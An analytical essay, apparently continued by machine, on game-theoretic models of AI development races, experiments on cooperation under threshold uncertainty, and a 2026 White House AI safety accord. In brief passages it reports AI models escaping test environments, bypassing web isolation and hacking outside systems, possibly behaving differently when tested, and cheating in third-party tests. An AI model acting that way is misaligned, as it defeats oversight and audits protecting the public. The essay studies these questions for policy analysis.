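|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the formula more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, almost always choosing Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. At each risk level, this is the better of the two fixed plans for two players who can count on each other to behave alike.

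GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of 54% is very close to the human rate, but people reacted mainly to their rival's last move, which had little influence on GPT-5.4-nano. People's play also varied much more. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-loving instead of cautious raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, while raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed it by one point.

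It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model may be able to state the risk formula without being able to use it. The researchers tested understanding in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs.

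### What a private risk leaves out

Both studies keep the original model's private setback, which hurts only the player who has it. The loser of the race keeps its round payoffs however often it chose Unsafe, so at a maximum risk of 90% a player can do better by losing on purpose. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same expects 7 points, while one who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, escapes the setback and expects about 17. Losing would not protect a player from a catastrophe that harms everyone.

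The experiments therefore can't show whether people free ride on a rival's caution, or whether they rush because they expect a rival to endanger them anyway. They also can't show how people behave when they don't know the formula, because every player had it. Experiments on shared disasters, most of them designed with climate change in mind, address both gaps, but they don't include a race.

### A disaster that everyone shares

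Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten try to avoid a disaster by contributing enough to a common pool. The groups were just as successful when they were uncertain how much damage the disaster would do, but they failed when they were uncertain how much they had to contribute. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down.

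Each player could buy ten poker chips for the pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players first announced a non-binding group target and a non-binding personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to buy. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

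An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it is worthwhile only if

15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8.

So players who care only about their own expected earnings can sustain full cooperation when the range is 10 chips wide, but not when it is 20. For the group as a whole, eliminating the risk is worthwhile in every version of the game. With 500 students in all, and ten groups for each version, the results were:

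| Threshold | Average contribution of a group | Highest contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 159 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 160 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 139 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 130 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 107 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group had any chance. The theory was less accurate about how much people would contribute. It predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing once the range is too wide, but groups facing such ranges contributed between half and three quarters of the 150 chips they would have needed on average.

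The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty about the damage is harmless. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, its average is still €15, so the limit on R stays at 15.8 for a player who considers only expected earnings. If the disaster cost each player €30, the limit would be 31.6, and full cooperation would be possible even with a threshold between 135 and 165.

Every group in this experiment knew the risk function, although the threshold was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg changed how steeply the known risk falls, and that was enough to turn success into failure. With a threshold between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth removes exactly one percentage point of risk, so risk falls linearly, as in the 2013 race model. With a threshold between 145 and 155, each chip within the range removes ten points.

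### When even the odds are unknown

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) did not give players a formula for the risk. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute €0, €2 or €4. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

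Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the last ten, a participant in a separate room distributed 52 balls among those thirteen values without knowing the purpose. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold. Nobody, including the experimenters, knew the odds during the game.

| What the group knew | Average total | Range of totals | Groups that gave at least €120 | Groups that gave at least €100 |
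|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121 | €120–126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds of each threshold | €101 | €58–122 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Only the possible thresholds | €83 | €26–118 | None | 4 of 10 |

When all thirteen thresholds are equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by contributing €100, which gives it a 46% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. A group of selfish players would have contributed €40 at most, so the €101 contribution isn't a failure of cooperation.

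The groups that didn't know the odds contributed less than the groups that did, and differed more from one another. With so few groups, the €18 gap could be due to chance, as it is only about 1.6 times its standard error. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

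These students don't seem to have planned for the worst case either, which is a threshold of €240 that a group can reach only by giving up all its money. A player who assumed that threshold would give up on prevention, contribute nothing and keep 10% of the €40.

When the threshold was uncertain, a group's early contributions strongly predicted its later ones. In groups that didn't know the odds, the correlation between first-round and later contributions was 0.78, while the targets that players had proposed predicted little. Afterwards, 40% of the players in these groups said they had contributed less than planned because others had contributed little, compared with 3% in the groups that knew the threshold.

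Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the game with 240 people and thresholds between $0 and $240, but gave some groups better information partway through. After five rounds, some groups learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The narrower warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, and the wider one didn't help. If AI developers are in a similar position, safety tests that only roughly locate a danger may do little to make them cooperate.

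### What carries over to race models

Participants in the race experiment knew the risk formula as fully as race models assume, but they hardly responded when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. Players in the poker-chip game did respond to a change in the formula, roughly where the theory predicted. One likely reason for the difference is that the poker-chip players had an obvious target of about 15 chips each and could announce their intentions first, while the racers couldn't communicate and had to weigh a growing risk over an unknown number of rounds.

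In both kinds of experiment, people reacted to one another's choices. Racers tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move, and contributors cut back when others gave little. A model in which each team chooses its safety level once, like the 2013 model, leaves out these reactions. Teams that would settle on a moderate level of safety in such a model might become much more or much less careful in a repeated game, depending on who moves first and how.

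The threshold experiments also suggest that not knowing where the threshold is matters more than not knowing the odds. In a race model with a smooth, known formula, one more unit of care adds only a little safety, and cooperation in the poker-chip game failed under those conditions. Not knowing the odds may make cooperation somewhat harder still. A sharp threshold in a known place would make cooperation much easier, so a modeller who assumed one without evidence would probably be too optimistic. But nobody wins a prize for contributing less in these games, and a large enough prize could undo cooperation even when everyone knows the threshold. None of these experiments combines a race, a shared disaster and an unknown formula.

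The stakes were small in all the experiments. In the race, participants got £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 14p each from the race, compared with £1.18 if both always chose Safe, so they had only about £1 each to gain from working out the expected payoffs. A laboratory with billions at stake can pay people to do that calculation, so the participants' indifference to the risk level may not carry over to laboratories. In the poker-chip game, players could lose only the €15 the experimenters had just given them.

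The theory's predictions depend on ratios of payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by a billion would not change them. In the poker-chip game, the disaster cost each player about 16 times as much as an expensive chip. If a developer would lose 10,000 times as much from an AI catastrophe as from a unit of safety effort, the same formula would allow cooperation over a range of uncertainty 10,000 units wide. The breakdown of cooperation between the ranges 145–155 and 140–160 therefore can't be used to estimate how much uncertainty laboratories or states could tolerate.

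States can also negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheating, whereas the students could only make promises, with no penalty for breaking them. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it does not deter countries enough, so they need enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

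## How does the verdict on the White House Accord depend on the model?

The leading American AI companies made the White House Accord, an agreement about safety, in September 2026. It isn't backed by anything like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Whether it achieves anything depends on what one assumes about safety effort, so it is a useful test case.

On 29 September, US president Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy the most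 advanced models are to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
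4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that they face no penalties and no limit on speed, and need not publish the audits. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

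*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already used several of these practices, and that they had not always worked. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In one, an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that, within days of the signing, Trump rejected such calls. By late November, many employees of two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly thought their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release.

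### Why Gan expects no slowdown

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. In Gan's model, a lab chooses its speed by weighing its impatience and its chance of the prize against its share of the danger. The accord leaves each lab's gain from speeding up essentially unchanged, so the labs still put half their computing power into capability research. Making the four layers compulsory would not help either, because each lab could still choose its own speed.

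Gan allows that audits might lower the risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 10% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 59%, which by Gan's equation for arrival dates would shorten the race from 18 months to 17. Even the 25% safety share considered earlier leaves a risk above 50%.

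So if the accord worked this way, it would make the race slightly faster as well as safer. The benefit would be small if the companies already do most of what they promised. By Gan's equations, raising the safety share from 5% to 6% would lower the risk only to between 73% and 74%.

The verdict depends on an assumption about what audits do. In Gan's model, audits can increase safety research or make it more productive, but they never delay anything. But the signatories also promised to fix what the auditors find, which can take time.

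Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would take one lab a month to fix. With Gan's figures, the delay lowers the lab's expected payoff by 0.25% through impatience and by about 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. The lab will fix the fault willingly only if the fix, delay included, lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points. This is a third of Gan's 8.3 points, which are for a month's delay at all three labs. For the fix to benefit the three labs together, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough, since one of them will win the prize anyway. A fix that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 74.5% would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 2 points, so the labs would jointly want it, but a racing lab would not make it willingly.

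This calculation, which Gan does not make, suggests that the accord could slow the race after all if board committees insisted on such fixes. If a signatory stopped a training run for several weeks because of an audit, that would count against Gan's verdict. A delayed release would be weaker evidence, because the company could continue its research in the meantime.

### If an auditor could measure safety

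In the 2013 model, everyone knows how much risk remains at each level of care, so an auditor could in principle check a lab's safety exactly. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider audits, but their formulas imply that an accord would need only a modest penalty.

The two bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities (µ = 1, e = 1) face a 50% risk of disaster. If they agree to choose total safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. The most profitable way to cheat is to cut safety to 0.82, which raises the cheat's payoff to only 0.544. A penalty worth 4.5% of the prize, such as a fine or a loss of customers, would therefore be enough to deter cheating by a team that trusted its rival. If the prize were $2 trillion, roughly the valuation that Basu says Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed towards, the penalty would be $90 billion.

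If auditors catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large as it would be if they caught every breach. If each team expects the other to cheat, both will go back to a safety level of 0.5 unless the expected penalty for cheating is more than 12.5% of the prize.

On this reading, "morally binding" might almost be good enough, provided that the audits were public and a bad result was expensive for the lab. But this reading assumes that auditors can measure the chance of disaster, which would be hard to defend if two competent auditors examined the same lab and gave very different estimates.

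### What the regular meetings could add

The signatories' meetings may matter more than the audits if safety knowledge spreads easily. Suppose the three labs in Gan's model do different safety research and share all of it. Each then learns as if its safety share were three times as large, which under Gan's square-root rule makes it learn 1.37 times as fast. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a risk of about 63%, which allows for the labs' decision to race faster. If the meetings somehow doubled the rate of learning, the risk would be 44%. Gan calculated the effects of faster learning, but their link to the meetings is an inference.

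The assumption that the accord would spread safety knowledge among developers is probably generous. The companies agreed to discuss standards and best practices, which may be more about how to run an audit than how to align the next model. Gan also notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and cautious lawyers could limit what the companies tell one another. Developers outside the accord, including Chinese ones, might learn nothing from the meetings.

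If knowledge is spreading, the weaker signatories should catch up on problems that another signatory has largely solved. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as OpenAI's best model. Such a gap could have many causes, but if it persisted after a year of meetings, there would be reason to doubt that the meetings were spreading much knowledge.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

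The accord looks better under Leveson's view of safety, because most of the accord is about who checks whom. Gan accepts that the racing model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

Some evidence suggests that oversight was the weak point. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, someone had already found the danger, and a larger research budget would not have made the executives listen, though an independent board committee might have.

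In the earlier invented example of a safety review team, the risk is 8% when managers act on a quarter of the findings. If a board committee got them to act on nine tenths, the risk would fall to 2.8% with the same team and budget. The example shows how the accord could do a lot of good without changing anything Gan's model counts as safety effort.

There are also reasons for doubt. The internal team and the outside auditor both examine the controls, so everyone could miss a danger that the controls were not designed to detect. The protective systems operated as intended in the Warsaw accident and the Moerdijk explosion, so checking that they did would not have prevented either one. Sagan's worry about guards applies too, since each group of checkers may take less care because it expects the others to be watching. The board committee must see that problems get fixed, but the terms Mascellino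 describes do not expressly give it the power to stop a training run.

One test of this reading would be whether another serious incident occurs after staff have warned about it, the board committee has received the warning and the company has carried on anyway. The number of reported incidents would be a poor test, because better monitoring finds more of them.

### What an audit could reveal

If nobody knows the risk formula, an audit may be most valuable for the information it produces. In the game where winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9, two rivals who trust each other can pause only if they put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. Suppose both think there is a 75% chance that the true figure is 5% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. Their average is 8.75%, so both build, and each has an expected payoff of −0.79.

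Suppose an auditor finds the true figure and publishes it. The rivals race as before if it is 5%, but can both pause if it is 20%. Before the audit, each rival's expected payoff is −0.34, a loss less than half as large as without the audit. But if only one rival sees a result of 20%, it knows that the other still assumes 8.75% and will build, so it builds too. On this reading, an accord that does not require companies to publish their audits gives up most of the benefit. This is again an inference, and it assumes an audit far better than any real one.

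Real audits can rule out frequent failures much more easily than rare ones. An auditor who sees no escapes in 3,000 test runs can be 95% confident only that the model escapes in fewer than about one run in a thousand, and a company might run the model millions of times a day. The model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, a warning that gave only a rough location for the threshold did not help people cooperate, and an audit of this kind would probably locate the danger very roughly.

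Audit results can also be published only in part, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. If the signatories still disagreed about the danger as much as before after several rounds of audits, or if bad results never changed anyone's plans, the audits would not be working as this reading assumes.

### The call to pace the frontier

Earlier in September, several leaders of the same companies had instead backed pacing frontier development. Amodei called for it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

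These proposals were about speed, which the accord doesn't cover. Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but competition, profit and opposition from Trump stood in the way. The proposals therefore relied on collaboration between companies and, to some extent, on regulation. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) notes that many of the executives who gathered at the White House two weeks later had called for a slowdown.

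In Gan's model, a binding rule on speed would reduce the risk far more than the accord would, but a voluntary rule would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab cut its capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 68%. If all three had to do so, it would fall to 52%.

The labs in Gan's model each choose a speed once and keep it, so none of them can reward a rival for slowing down. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other at any time, and over a middle range of danger they will either race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. In that range, a public call by several chief executives might lead the firms to pace instead of race, if each came to believe that the others would reciprocate. The paper appeared five days before the accord and does not discuss it, but its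 result on secrecy implies that the accord would make pacing easier if audits let each company see what its rivals had built but not yet released.

The two models differ on how much rivals slow down when one lab does, which people could observe. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its capability research to 10%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 46%. If a leading company slowed down sharply and its rivals slowed almost as much without being required to, that would be evidence against Gan's account of the race.
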